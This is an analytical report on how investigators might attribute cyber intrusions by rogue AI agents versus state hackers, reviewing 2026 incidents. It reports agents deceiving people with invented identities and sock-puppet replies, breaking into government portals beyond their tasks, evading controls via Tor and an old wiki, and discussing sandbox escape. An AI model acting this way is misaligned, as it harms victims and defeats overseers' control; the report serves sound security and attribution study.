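In late July, a student caught an agent attacking a piece of software and was sure the attacker was a person. The agent was part of a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. AISI had set seven models a hacking challenge, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

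In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into myNetwork, a free network-scanning program on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to AISI's technical report, excerpted in Willison (2026), the agent had searched the internet for keywords from its task and had apparently mistaken the project for part of the task.

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, spotted the code and posted a public warning. Using the account miraholt31, the agent replied that the code was harmless. It then used a second account, in the name of a German engineer called Lena Brandt, to support the first reply. According to AISI's summary of its reasoning, the agent planned to wait a few minutes before posting the second reply so that it would look independent. It also emailed the project's two maintainers under invented identities.

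Demir did not change his position, and the project's creator rejected the code. Demir told Reuters that he had thought the other party was human "because it was clearly lying to me" (republished by Carrier Management, 2026). He learned that it was not human when AISI contacted him.

Demir recognised the attack but was wrong about the operator. He did not suspect any country, but a government investigator might have, because the agent behaved like a state in several ways. The agent's method, tampering with software to reach its users, is known as a supply-chain attack, and Russian spies used one to enter US government networks in the SolarWinds campaign of 2020. The agent also invented people, edited its earlier activity to look harmless after Demir challenged it, and sent traffic through Tor, which disguises its origin. AISI found that the agent had used Tor only to get around restrictions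 on GitHub.

The agent's use of Tor also led to its discovery. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, and staff shut down every run within an hour. If AISI had missed this, an outside investigator would have had to trace the agent back through Tor. An investigator who managed this would have found a computer run by the British government, and could easily have concluded that Britain had ordered an attack on open-source software, when nobody had.

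### The Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the chronology, based on documents that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra (18 June in the United States), it retrieved public and non-public data from the Medicare portal.

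OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff did not see the email until the following afternoon, and they confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a vulnerability. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 23 September.

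OpenAI apologised six days later. According to Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, it had waited because it wanted to give the government a full account. OpenAI's agents had also breached the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and the Victorian Department of Health.

The Australian government did not know about the breach for 83 days, so it had no suspect during that time. It then learned of both the intrusion and the culprit from the email.

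Some security researchers doubted that the agent had hacked anything. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived copies of the portal's code and found that it sent visitors who wanted statistics to a guest service that required no login. The agent might therefore have done what the site told it to do. Albanese had said it obtained internal file names and wrote files to the server. But the portal's code may have published those names to every visitor, and the files may have been chart images that the portal created whenever somebody requested one. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense.

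OpenAI's email of 10 September, which later became public, makes the innocent explanation harder to accept. The company wrote that its model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, and had used this to read parts of internal program files and to create a small test file and read it back. Guest access would explain why the agent needed no password, but a visitor to a statistics site should not be able to run instructions on its server, and the file the agent created was a test file, not a chart. Services Australia's testers also helped to confirm the vulnerability. The evidence now favours a real breach, although at the time of the dispute neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs, which could have settled the question.

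The guest access may also help explain why nobody noticed, because an intruder who comes in through a public page without stealing a password looks much like any other visitor. But Albanese said the portal had repeatedly refused the agent's requests, and a monitoring team could have caught a run of refusals before dawn.

### The German wiki

In late May, agents began posting on DSEWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone could edit. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. Over six weeks the agents left about 18,000 messages. TagTeam's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports that they gave themselves 3,700 names. The agents were taking a timed test of web research and used the wiki to share answers.

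Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, explains how the agents were able to post. OpenAI's controls apparently let them read web pages but blocked them from submitting anything to most sites. The wiki ran software more than 20 years old that accepted edits even when they were sent as requests to read a page.

A moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and cleaned them up as spam. The agents later worked out that somebody was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so they made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". Their activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return in early July.

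Strong clues suggested that the agents were OpenAI's. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Anyone can choose such a name, but about 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI often uses, and the posting ended abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI had looked at the site. A moderator clearing spam from a neglected wiki had little reason to collect these clues.

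Sydney Von Arx and three other independent researchers gave the explanation on 4 September. They had gone looking for AI agents on the internet because of the Hugging Face attack. They asked an AI model, Kimi K3, what kinds of software would accept a post disguised as a request to read, and it suggested early wikis. Unnamed sources told Reuters that OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks. The company confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it.

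Posting on an open wiki is not really an intrusion, though the agents discussed ways to attack the site and impersonate its moderators. Researchers soon found more than ten other sites that agents had used in the same way. In *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026), carried by The Express Tribune, Reuters judged that this behaviour did not amount to hacking.

Volunteers joined the search by looking for the agents' odd names and repeated phrases. They found likely agent activity on at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that the volunteers had not linked most of the new sites to any company. Like Hugging Face in July, they could recognise an agent but could not tell who was running it.

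Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that agents collected access keys that users had carelessly left exposed online and used them to download data from an FBI crime statistics site. The data was meant for the public, and the agents got around only the limits on automated access. But an FBI investigator who checked the keys would have first reached their owners, who had nothing to do with the download, just as the investigators in Lin's example reach Karen in Arkansas.

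### The attempts on American and Canadian sites

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found cases in which agents had tried cruder forms of hacking. Its first report, published on 23 September, covered attempts in May and June on the Australian health institute, the University of New Mexico's digital library and Data USA, a statistics site. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) quotes the New York Times as saying that OpenAI had confirmed all three. The agents had ordinary data-gathering tasks and turned to hacking when they could not get the data from a site. Transluce found no evidence that the attempts had worked.

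A week later, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) reported two more attempts in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*. On 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site. One of them contained a basic SQL injection, a database command entered in a field meant to hold only a value. On 28 May and 9 June, agents looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911 sent 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, and 13 of these carried attack code.

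AI agents' attempts on US Education Department and Canadian archive sites both failed. Officials in the two countries found no sign of compromise, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026). Transluce told the Education Department on 25 September, 100 days after the activity.

The agents at the Education Department were very probably OpenAI's. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", and Smalley and Greig treat the attempt as one of the company's incidents. The owner of the agents in the Canadian case has not been established. Cable and colleagues decline to attribute that case to OpenAI with confidence, and say only that the tactics and timing resemble activity they have attributed to the company.

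An investigator could have misread the Education Department's records in at least two ways. The agents sent their requests through Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that fetches pages on demand, so an investigator would presumably have traced them to Portugal. The requests also matched a question about school counsellors and racial bullying in DeepSearchQA, a set of research tasks that Google published for testing AI models. Someone who recognised the question but overlooked the tag might have suspected Google.

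Agents in the same set of records had also probed sites belonging to the White House and the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce, using aggressive methods that stopped short of hacking. An intelligence analyst who saw only those targets and the foreign relay could have mistaken the probing for a rival state's reconnaissance, although the questions about school counsellors and old divorces fit that explanation poorly.

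### How the cases compare

| Case | What the agents did | Did the victim notice? | What did the victim think it was? | Who explained it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests, from April | Broke into three organisations | Two did not; Anthropic had not reached the third | Nothing, as far as is known | Anthropic, from its own records |
| Meta's test | Broke into one unnamed organisation | Not known | Not known | Meta |
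| AISI's tests, 25–28 July | Took 19 unsanctioned actions, including an attempt to plant malicious code | Yes, a student did | A human hacker | AISI |
| Medicare portal, 19 June | Retrieved non-public data | No | Nothing | OpenAI |
| German wiki, May–July | Left about 18,000 messages | Yes, a moderator did | Spam | Independent researchers, then OpenAI |
| Australian health institute, University of New Mexico and Data USA, May–June | Probed for weaknesses | Not known | Not known | Transluce, then OpenAI |
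| US Education Department, 17 June | Sent over 200,000 requests, including one crude attack | Apparently not | Nothing, as far as is known | Transluce |
| Library and Archives Canada, 28 May and 9 June | Sent 899 requests, 13 with attack code | Apparently not | Nothing, as far as is known | Transluce, without naming an owner |

At this level of damage, most victims didn't notice the intrusion, so they attributed it to no one. Demir and the wiki's moderator misread what they saw, but neither blamed a country. A government can mistake a rogue AI for a rival state only if it notices the intrusion.

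No official is known to have suspected a foreign state in any of these cases, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because officials hardly ever faced an unexplained intrusion. Those in Canberra and Washington heard about the activity from people who told them at the same time that an AI agent was responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive did have to guess who was responsible. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) quotes him as saying that people who hear of a cyberattack think of nation states and hacker groups, not of a company like OpenAI.

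Most of the explanations also go back to a single detection. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, which led OpenAI to review its past runs and find the Australian breaches. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review, and the attack on Hugging Face prompted the search that uncovered the wiki. AISI is the clear exception, because its own alarm went off. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion in July, several of the others might still be unknown.

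### Why these cases are a poor guide to a crisis

Nearly all the agents in the explained cases were being tested or trained, so a developer or testing body could admit responsibility. If an agent had escaped or been built on an open-weight model, there might have been nobody to do so. Explanations came late even when a developer had full records. OpenAI took 83 days to write to Services Australia, and the wiki's story came out more than three months after the first posts. A government in a crisis would have to decide what an intrusion meant much sooner than that.

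Most of the agents also did little to hide who they belonged to. Agents that call themselves "OpenAIResearcher" are easier to trace than an intruder that carefully hides its identity. The AISI agent, which invented an engineer and used Tor, was the most deceptive and the one that convinced somebody he was fighting a human.

The targets were mostly minor, such as statistics portals, a library catalogue and a forgotten wiki. A defence ministry watches its networks more closely than a statistics office does, so the low detection rate in 2026 may not apply to the intrusions where a mistake would matter most.

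A more basic problem is that the table includes an intrusion only if somebody has discovered that an agent was behind it. Suppose an agent broke into a government's network in the spring of 2026, and the government detected the intrusion, blamed a rival's intelligence service and told nobody. Its classified files would record the intrusion as the rival's work, and no count of rogue AI incidents would include it. The absence of wrongly blamed states from the table is therefore to be expected whether such mistakes are rare or common.

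## Speed, scale and persistence as clues

A victim's logs record when an intruder was active, so investigators can usually study the intruder's pace before they know its motive. Professional hackers sleep, take holidays and wait for colleagues to finish their part, but an AI agent doesn't need to. States and criminals now use agents that work at this pace too, so an intrusion that runs for days without a break might be theirs, even if it looks like the work of an AI that nobody sent.

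### How fast people work

The Chinese officers charged in 2014 kept Shanghai office hours, and a group's holidays can also help identify it. In 2015 the security company FireEye reported that a group it called APT29 seemed to stop work on Russian holidays and keep hours that fitted Moscow's time zone. FireEye suspected the Russian government because of the organisations the group spied on and the data it took, with its hours and holidays as supporting evidence. The time zone alone would not have been enough, since Moscow shares it with Istanbul, Riyadh and Nairobi.

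Many criminals prefer to work when the victim's staff are at home, so activity at 3 a.m. is not a sign of a machine. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) draws on 661 cases that the company's responders handled in the year to October 2025, mostly at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. Attackers launched 88% of the ransomware and carried out 79% of the data thefts outside the victim's business hours.

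Investigators also look at dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and its discovery. The security company Mandiant, which belongs to Google, publishes figures from its own investigations each year, and Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, summarises those for 2025. Together with Sophos' figures they give a rough baseline for human intruders:

| Measure | Time | Whose cases |
|---|---|---|
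| Median dwell time, all intrusions | 14 days | Mandiant |
| Median dwell time, espionage | 122 days | Mandiant |
| Dwell time reached with BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that spies use | Nearly 400 days | Mandiant |
| Median dwell time, mostly smaller organisations | 3 days | Sophos |
| Median time from entry to the attempt on Active Directory, which controls a network's accounts | 3.4 hours | Sophos |
| Time from the start of an attack to data theft | About 79 hours | Sophos |

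Spies stay in a network for a long time because they want to keep reading the victim's secrets. They hide on routers and other network devices that ordinary security software doesn't cover. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they find such an intruder, they can no longer see how it got in. The overall median time before an intrusion was detected rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025, and Mandiant attributes most of the rise to long-term espionage and to North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities.

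Ransomware gangs have become very fast without much help from AI. One group often breaks in and passes the access to another, which locks the files. Kutscher reports that the median time between the break-in and the hand-over fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The delay shrank because the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the original infection. An investigator who took the lack of a pause between phases as proof of an AI would have wrongly attributed many ordinary criminal attacks to one.

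### What changes when an agent does the work

An agent can work day and night as long as somebody pays for its computing power or it can steal some. It can fail hundreds of times and carry on, as the agents at Hugging Face did. The larger change is in scale. To attack thirty organisations at once, a human team has to find, train and trust more people, while an operator using agents can start more copies. That need for people is why a very broad campaign used to suggest a government or a big gang.

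A rogue agent's activity may still follow human working hours. The OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal before dawn in Canberra, when it was between 11 a.m. and noon in San Francisco. One visit doesn't establish a pattern, but if American engineers tend to start their agents' jobs in the morning, the agents' intrusions will tend to fall in American office hours, even though no engineer asked for them. An investigator who correctly inferred from this pattern that people were involved might also wrongly conclude that they wanted the break-ins.

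Dwell time is a worse guide, because it depends on the defender as much as on the intruder. Agents were in Hugging Face's production systems for about three days, the median for Sophos' mostly criminal cases. The Medicare agent was active for about an hour, but Services Australia heard about it 83 days later. Counting those 83 days as dwell time would have put the agent closer to spies than to ransomware gangs.

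An agent that had escaped its developer's control might stay in a network for months. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) describes ways such agents could keep themselves running, such as building a network of proxies to hide behind, maintaining operational security and starting more copies of themselves. An agent that depended on stolen machines would lose computing power whenever a victim found it, so it would have reason to be quiet and patient. Investigators would then see the long dwell time and careful upkeep that they associate with espionage. The paper also predicts that states will use such agents, so even an investigator who recognised one could not assume that it had escaped.

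### Worms

Software was breaking into computers faster than any human team could long before language models existed. In January 2003, a worm called Slammer, a program that copied itself from one computer to the next without anyone's help, spread across the internet. The number of machines it had infected at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, and it reached about 90% of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes. Nobody has publicly identified its author.

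WannaCry, a worm that locked files and demanded a ransom, spread to more than 200,000 computers in May 2017. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for it seven months later. NotPetya followed in June 2017, and the same governments attributed it to the Russian military. All three worms spread at a speed no team of people could match, but that speed did not help distinguish a North Korean worm from a Russian one or from one whose author is still unknown.

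The nearest precedent for a stray agent is the worm that Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released in November 1988. Morris said he had not meant to do damage, but the worm kept reinfecting machines until they slowed to a crawl. By a common estimate, it reached about 6,000 computers, a large part of the internet at the time. The worm's behaviour was a bad guide to Morris's intentions. A newspaper reporter identified him after one of his friends let slip his initials.

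Agents are harder to interpret than worms. A worm follows a routine that somebody wrote, so analysts who take the code apart can learn something about what the author intended, even if the author made mistakes. Somebody also builds and starts an agent, but the agent chooses many of its own steps, and the program that runs it may contain nothing about the victim.

### Directed campaigns at the same pace

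State-sponsored hackers can also use AI agents, so an intrusion at an agent's pace is not necessarily the work of a rogue AI. The best-known example is a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and labelled GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group that the company judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the attempts succeeded.

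People chose the targets and built the framework that ran Claude. Claude then inspected the targets' systems, looked for the most valuable databases, wrote code to exploit flaws, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. It also wrote up the results for the next stage. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several a second. The stray agents at Hugging Face averaged only one recorded action every 11 seconds on their busiest day, although requests and recorded actions aren't quite the same measure.

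Some security specialists did not believe the account. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica he doubted that attackers could get models to do things nobody else could. Others complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces they could check. Anthropic first gave the speed as "thousands of requests per second" and corrected it the next day. The company also reported that Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as stolen secrets, which it called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

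Companies that respond to break-ins were sceptical about AI's role in the attacks of 2025. Sophos' responders could verify only one use of generative AI by an attacker in that year's cases, a faked video. The company wrote that enthusiasm was "vastly outpacing evidence". Kutscher likewise did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI.

The scepticism about the year is only weak evidence against Anthropic's account of this campaign. Sophos mostly works for small organisations, which a Chinese espionage group would be unlikely to focus on. Responders also see an attack from the victim's side, where it is hard to tell whether a person or a model wrote a command, while Anthropic could see the instructions people gave to Claude. Tentler's general doubt is less convincing now. The agents at Hugging Face broke in without any human direction, so it is no longer hard to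 believe that agents could do most of the work in a campaign run by human operators. Anthropic is still the only source for the figure of 80 to 90%.

The figure matters less for attribution than the dispute over it suggests. It measures how much of the work the AI did, but people still chose whom to attack. Anthropic would have reached the same conclusion about the sponsor even if those people had done half the work themselves.

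The operators had also deceived Claude by telling it that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was carrying out defensive tests, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked innocent on their own. If one of the thirty victims had recovered Claude's working notes, as Hugging Face recovered its intruders' monologues, the notes might have described an authorised security test. Investigators could then have mistaken an intruder sent by a government for a test agent that had strayed.

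### Taiwan, a week before Hugging Face

From 1 to 4 July 2026, agents attacked Taiwanese government networks in twelve waves. Dream, an Israeli security company, published its findings on 12 August. According to the summary in Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, the agents started from a single government portal, mapped 21 connected systems, compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. They then reached the nuclear safety agency, seven energy companies, some of the government's IT suppliers and a government email system.

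Dream had found the attackers' whole workspace, an archive of about 1,400 files. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* reports that the operators had built their framework on the open-source agent platforms Hermes and OpenClaw. The framework ran up to eight agents at a time, each with its own target or technique. Paganini (2026), citing the Financial Times in *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan*, reports that the framework changed tactics by itself whenever something blocked it.

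This closely resembles the intrusion at Hugging Face that began on 9 July. Both attacks were over within five days and used many agents in parallel, which switched to another route when one failed. An analyst who compared only their pace might well have put them in the same cluster, and would then have blamed a suspected Chinese operator for a test that went wrong at OpenAI.

OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack* reports that Dream named no group behind the Taiwan campaign but pointed to strong evidence that the attackers used simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs found that the activity came from overseas, according to SecurityBuzz's *AI Agents Autonomously Breached Taiwan Government Networks in Four Days*. Neither Taiwan nor Dream has confirmed who the attackers were. Language is weak evidence of a sponsor,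 but it does show that somebody had set the framework up for a purpose, which the timing of the twelve waves could not have shown.

It is less clear how much the operators did during the four days. Amir Becker, Dream's chief strategy officer, called the autonomy unprecedented for an attack on a government, but OODA Loop more cautiously described a purported "near-autonomous" attack. With twelve waves in four days, a person would have had time to read the results of one wave and start the next, but the framework could also have done this by itself.

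### exploit_agent and the ready-made frameworks

On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a system, exploit_agent, that needed even less supervision. Otto (2026) explains in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the system continuously compares the code of widely used software before and after a security fix to find where the flaw was. It then writes code to exploit the flaw and runs it against sites that have not yet installed the fix.

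A person would need some time to turn a single fix into a working attack. In the Sophos cases where investigators could identify the flaw, the median gap between a fix and the attack was 322 days. Very quick exploitation used to suggest a skilled, well-staffed group, which is one reason to suspect a state, but now it may only suggest that someone left an automated program running.

Google's analysts found exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left exposed. The server also held stolen data, scripts for guessing passwords, and scripts for installing web shells, which are small programs that let an intruder control a website remotely (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). One script removed web shells that other attackers had planted. The victims' data pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

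The case for Russian-speaking operators rests on comments in the code, and Google did not name a group or a state. One comment, in a configuration file, was an instruction to the user to enter the access keys for AI models there and not in a chat. This is good evidence that the system had human users, because an escaped AI running itself would have little need for such an instruction. But Google's analysts read the comment on the operator's server. A French media company with only its own logs would have seen a fast and noisy intruder with no visible human involvement.

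Noise is common to this generation of tools. Google's analysts write that the frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traffic and traces of code that make them easier to catch. So noise and haste don't show that an agent acted without direction, although both were conspicuous at Hugging Face.

Criminals and spies now use some of the same frameworks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) warns of "machine-speed intrusions" by people using ARTEX, an open-source agent framework made for security testing, and similar frameworks. The FBI said in an alert on 13 November that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, energy and other sectors. According to Markovic, both criminals seeking money and suspected Chinese espionage groups are trying out such tools, and one group linked to China was building its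 own framework.

Criminals can work as fast as state spies. CyberInsider reports that one financially motivated attacker used several agents to build and launch a large password-theft campaign in less than six hours. The title of ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group. If Hultquist is right, investigators should expect a state's intrusions to routinely show signs of AI.

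Activity through a holiday is no better as a test of whether people are behind an intrusion. The security company Trend Micro tracks a group that compromised six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026 with an AI agent's support. An analyst looking for a holiday break would not have seen the campaign stop for the New Year. But the details come from leaked conversations between the group and its agent, so people were working during that period too.

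### Moscow office hours in an AI-assisted campaign

Heavy use of AI doesn't always hide attackers' working hours. A group that the security company WithSecure calls GREYVIBE has attacked Ukrainian military, government, civilian and business targets since at least August 2025, using ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and an image generator throughout its operations. The group used AI to help make pictures for fake Ukrainian adult-club websites, through which it infected soldiers' phones and computers, and to help write its malware and the commands it ran on victims' machines.

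Even so, the operators' activity after breaking in followed Moscow working hours over several months. WithSecure could see this because LegionRelay, one of the group's AI-assisted programs, had design flaws that exposed part of the system behind it. The operators' and developers' machines were set to a Russian locale and Moscow time, and the code had many comments in Russian.

The group's working hours were still visible because of how it used AI. LegionRelay waited for an operator to send a command and then ran it. A model may have written the command, but it reached the victim only when a person sent it. In GTG-1002, people made only a few decisions in each campaign, and exploit_agent could go from a security fix to a break-in with nobody present. When fewer steps wait for a person, the logs show less of that person's working hours. WithSecure also had months of activity to examine, and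 office hours are much harder to see in an intrusion that is over in four days.

GREYVIBE's hours also did not settle who sponsored it. WithSecure has high confidence that the group's activities fit Russian state interests, because of its targets and what it did with its access. But the group also put a cryptocurrency miner on a few victims' machines, used joking file names such as "totallyunsus", and shared malware with criminal campaigns. WithSecure has moderate confidence that the group has ties to cybercrime, and cannot say how it is related to the Russian state. Its members might belong to a state unit, take tasks from one, or work alongside one in a mixed team.

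Activity that follows a regular working day shows that people were taking part, but the lack of such a pattern is much weaker evidence that no people were involved. A gap in the activity may not mean much either. The agents at Hugging Face also had a quiet day, and it wasn't because an operator was asleep.

### What the pace is worth as evidence

The value of a clue depends on how much more probable it is under one explanation than under another, a figure called the likelihood ratio. Suppose a government has 100 unexplained intrusions. People at keyboards carried out 80 of them, agents directed by a state or a criminal group carried out 18, and rogue AIs carried out 2. Suppose also that an agent works at an unmistakably mechanical pace 90% of the time, whoever sent it, and that a human team appears to do so 5% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show what the clue can do:

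| Explanation | Intrusions | Chance of a mechanical pace | Intrusions with that pace | Share of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at keyboards | 80 | 5% | 4 | 18% |
| Directed agent | 18 | 90% | 16.2 | 74% |
| Rogue AI | 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 8% |

The pace is strong evidence against people at keyboards, with a likelihood ratio of 18 in favour of an agent. It also makes a rogue AI four times as probable as before, which gives an investigator good reason to consider that explanation. But it raises the probability of a directed agent by the same factor, so a directed agent remains nine times as probable as a rogue AI. The likelihood ratio between those two explanations is 1, so the pace does not help to distinguish them.

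The real ratio may not be exactly 1. A state that wants to keep its access for months has a reason to slow its agents down, while a stray agent trying to finish a task usually doesn't. A loud, hurried intrusion would then be slightly less likely to come from a careful intelligence service. For now this effect is probably small, because the frameworks that suspected state groups are trying out are also loud. Google's analysts expect the tools to become stealthier. If states then run their agents quietly and stray agents stay loud, pace will become a more useful clue. But an escaped agent that wanted to avoid being switched off would also have a reason to stay quiet.

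The operator can also choose the pace. Rid and Buchanan warned in 2014 that working hours are easy to fake. But a human team imitating Tehran's office hours had to work them every day for months, while the operator of an agent can set the schedule once.

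## Odd targets and missing demands as clues

Investigators can't tell from an intruder's pace whether it is a state's agent or one that nobody sent, so they also ask what it wanted. They seldom have direct evidence of that and have to infer it from the victims and the stolen files. An AI with no government behind it could break into places no government cares about, and such odd targets can help investigators tell it apart from a state's agent. It would also have no political demands to make, but the lack of demands is more likely to point investigators towards a state.

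### From victims to a motive

US investigators combine the technical evidence with an analysis of intent, including the reasons for attacking a particular victim, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress. Zeltser, in *Six Signals for Threat Attribution*, splits the analysis of intent into who the victims were and what the intruder pursued once inside. The two can suggest different kinds of intruder, since a hotel chain could attract a spy looking for its guest register or a thief looking for its card payments.

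Analysts compare the evidence from an intrusion with known government aims and the ways criminals make money. This can suggest a suspect or rule one out. For instance, a group that makes its money by attacking online shops is unlikely to be behind intrusions into military networks.

Zeltser warns that neither part is enough alone, since intruders also choose targets because they are easy. Some groups also have more than one motive. US prosecutors accused people tied to APT41, a Chinese group, of stealing source code, the certificates that mark software as genuine, and customers' account data. That mixture became part of the argument that the group worked both for the state and for its own profit. If a rogue AI stole a similar mix, investigators would have a precedent for blaming a state group.

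### Spies, saboteurs and thieves

Salt Typhoon's activity is a good example of espionage. CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, announced a joint warning with the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners about Chinese state-sponsored intrusions that overlapped with the group's activity. The victims included telecommunications, government, transport, military and hotel networks. Hotels look odd on that list, but *China state-sponsored actors target networks globally*, NCSC-NZ's New Zealand version of the warning, explains that the combined data could let Chinese intelligence services track people's communications and movements.

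Volt Typhoon, another Chinese state group, did not fit that explanation. US agencies found it in the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, some of them on Guam, a Pacific island with large American military bases. The agencies wrote in a joint advisory, published in Australia as the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, that the group's targets and behaviour were not consistent with traditional espionage. They concluded with high confidence that it was pre-positioning, or gaining access in advance so that it could disrupt services later. TSA (2024), the US transport security agency, described a strategic shift in Chinese activity from espionage towards preparing for disruptive attacks in a crisis.

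When officials found that Volt Typhoon's targets did not fit espionage, they changed their view of what China wanted but did not doubt that China was responsible. They had other evidence of Chinese involvement, and their conclusion is probably right. But the case matters for rogue AI because Chinese hacking is now a ready explanation for an intruder that stays in a water company's network, takes little and asks for nothing.

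North Korea has also weakened the old rule that an intruder who steals money is a criminal rather than a state. In 2016 its hackers tried to take nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank and got away with $81 million. In February 2025 they stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, and the blockchain analysis company Elliptic put their total for that year at more than $2 billion. The money helps pay for the country's weapons programme, so the thefts serve a state interest even though the victims hold no secrets.

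Extortionists are the easiest to recognise, because they have to tell the victim what they want. Jadepuffer, the ransomware agent that Sysdig reported in July 2026, encrypted more than 1,300 configuration records, wrote its own ransom note and left a Bitcoin address. Early accounts said the attack had no human oversight. The Ukrainian-language article *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини* (Сизов, 2026) reports a correction from Sysdig's Michael Clark, who said a person had chosen the victim, provided the servers and supplied the stolen database password.

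The Jadepuffer agent also searched its victim's server for anything valuable. It took access keys for AI models, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets, all of which would also be useful to an AI trying to keep itself running. Without the ransom note, the victim would have struggled to tell from the stolen items whether the agent was working for a criminal, working for a state or acting on its own.

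### What the absence of demands rules out

Spies stay hidden because a victim who knows about them will throw them out. Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon made no demands, and neither did the Chinese intelligence officers who copied the security clearance files of millions of American government employees in a breach discovered in 2015. An intruder who takes files from a ministry and asks for nothing is acting as a foreign intelligence service normally does.

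Even a state that wants something rarely makes political demands, because it can't sign them and still deny the operation. The North Korean hackers who attacked Sony Pictures in 2014 did demand that the studio withdraw a film, but they used the name Guardians of Peace.

A missing ransom note is mainly evidence against extortion, and only after a while, because the note usually comes at the end of an attack. Investigators who catch an intruder on the second day may have interrupted a ransomware gang before it sent its note. Other criminals never contact the victim, because they make their money by selling stolen passwords or using the victim's machines to mine cryptocurrency. But these criminals usually leave signs of how they make money, and a defence ministry's planning papers are hard to sell. The less an intrusion looks like a way of making money, the more investigators will suspect a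 state.

Past cases make them more likely to stop there. The Congressional Research Service lists 44 campaigns against American victims between 2012 and 2024 that the US government attributed to states, and 33 that it attributed to foreign criminals. The service has no list of intrusions that nobody ordered. An investigator who learned from such cases and has ruled out criminals will think that only states are left.

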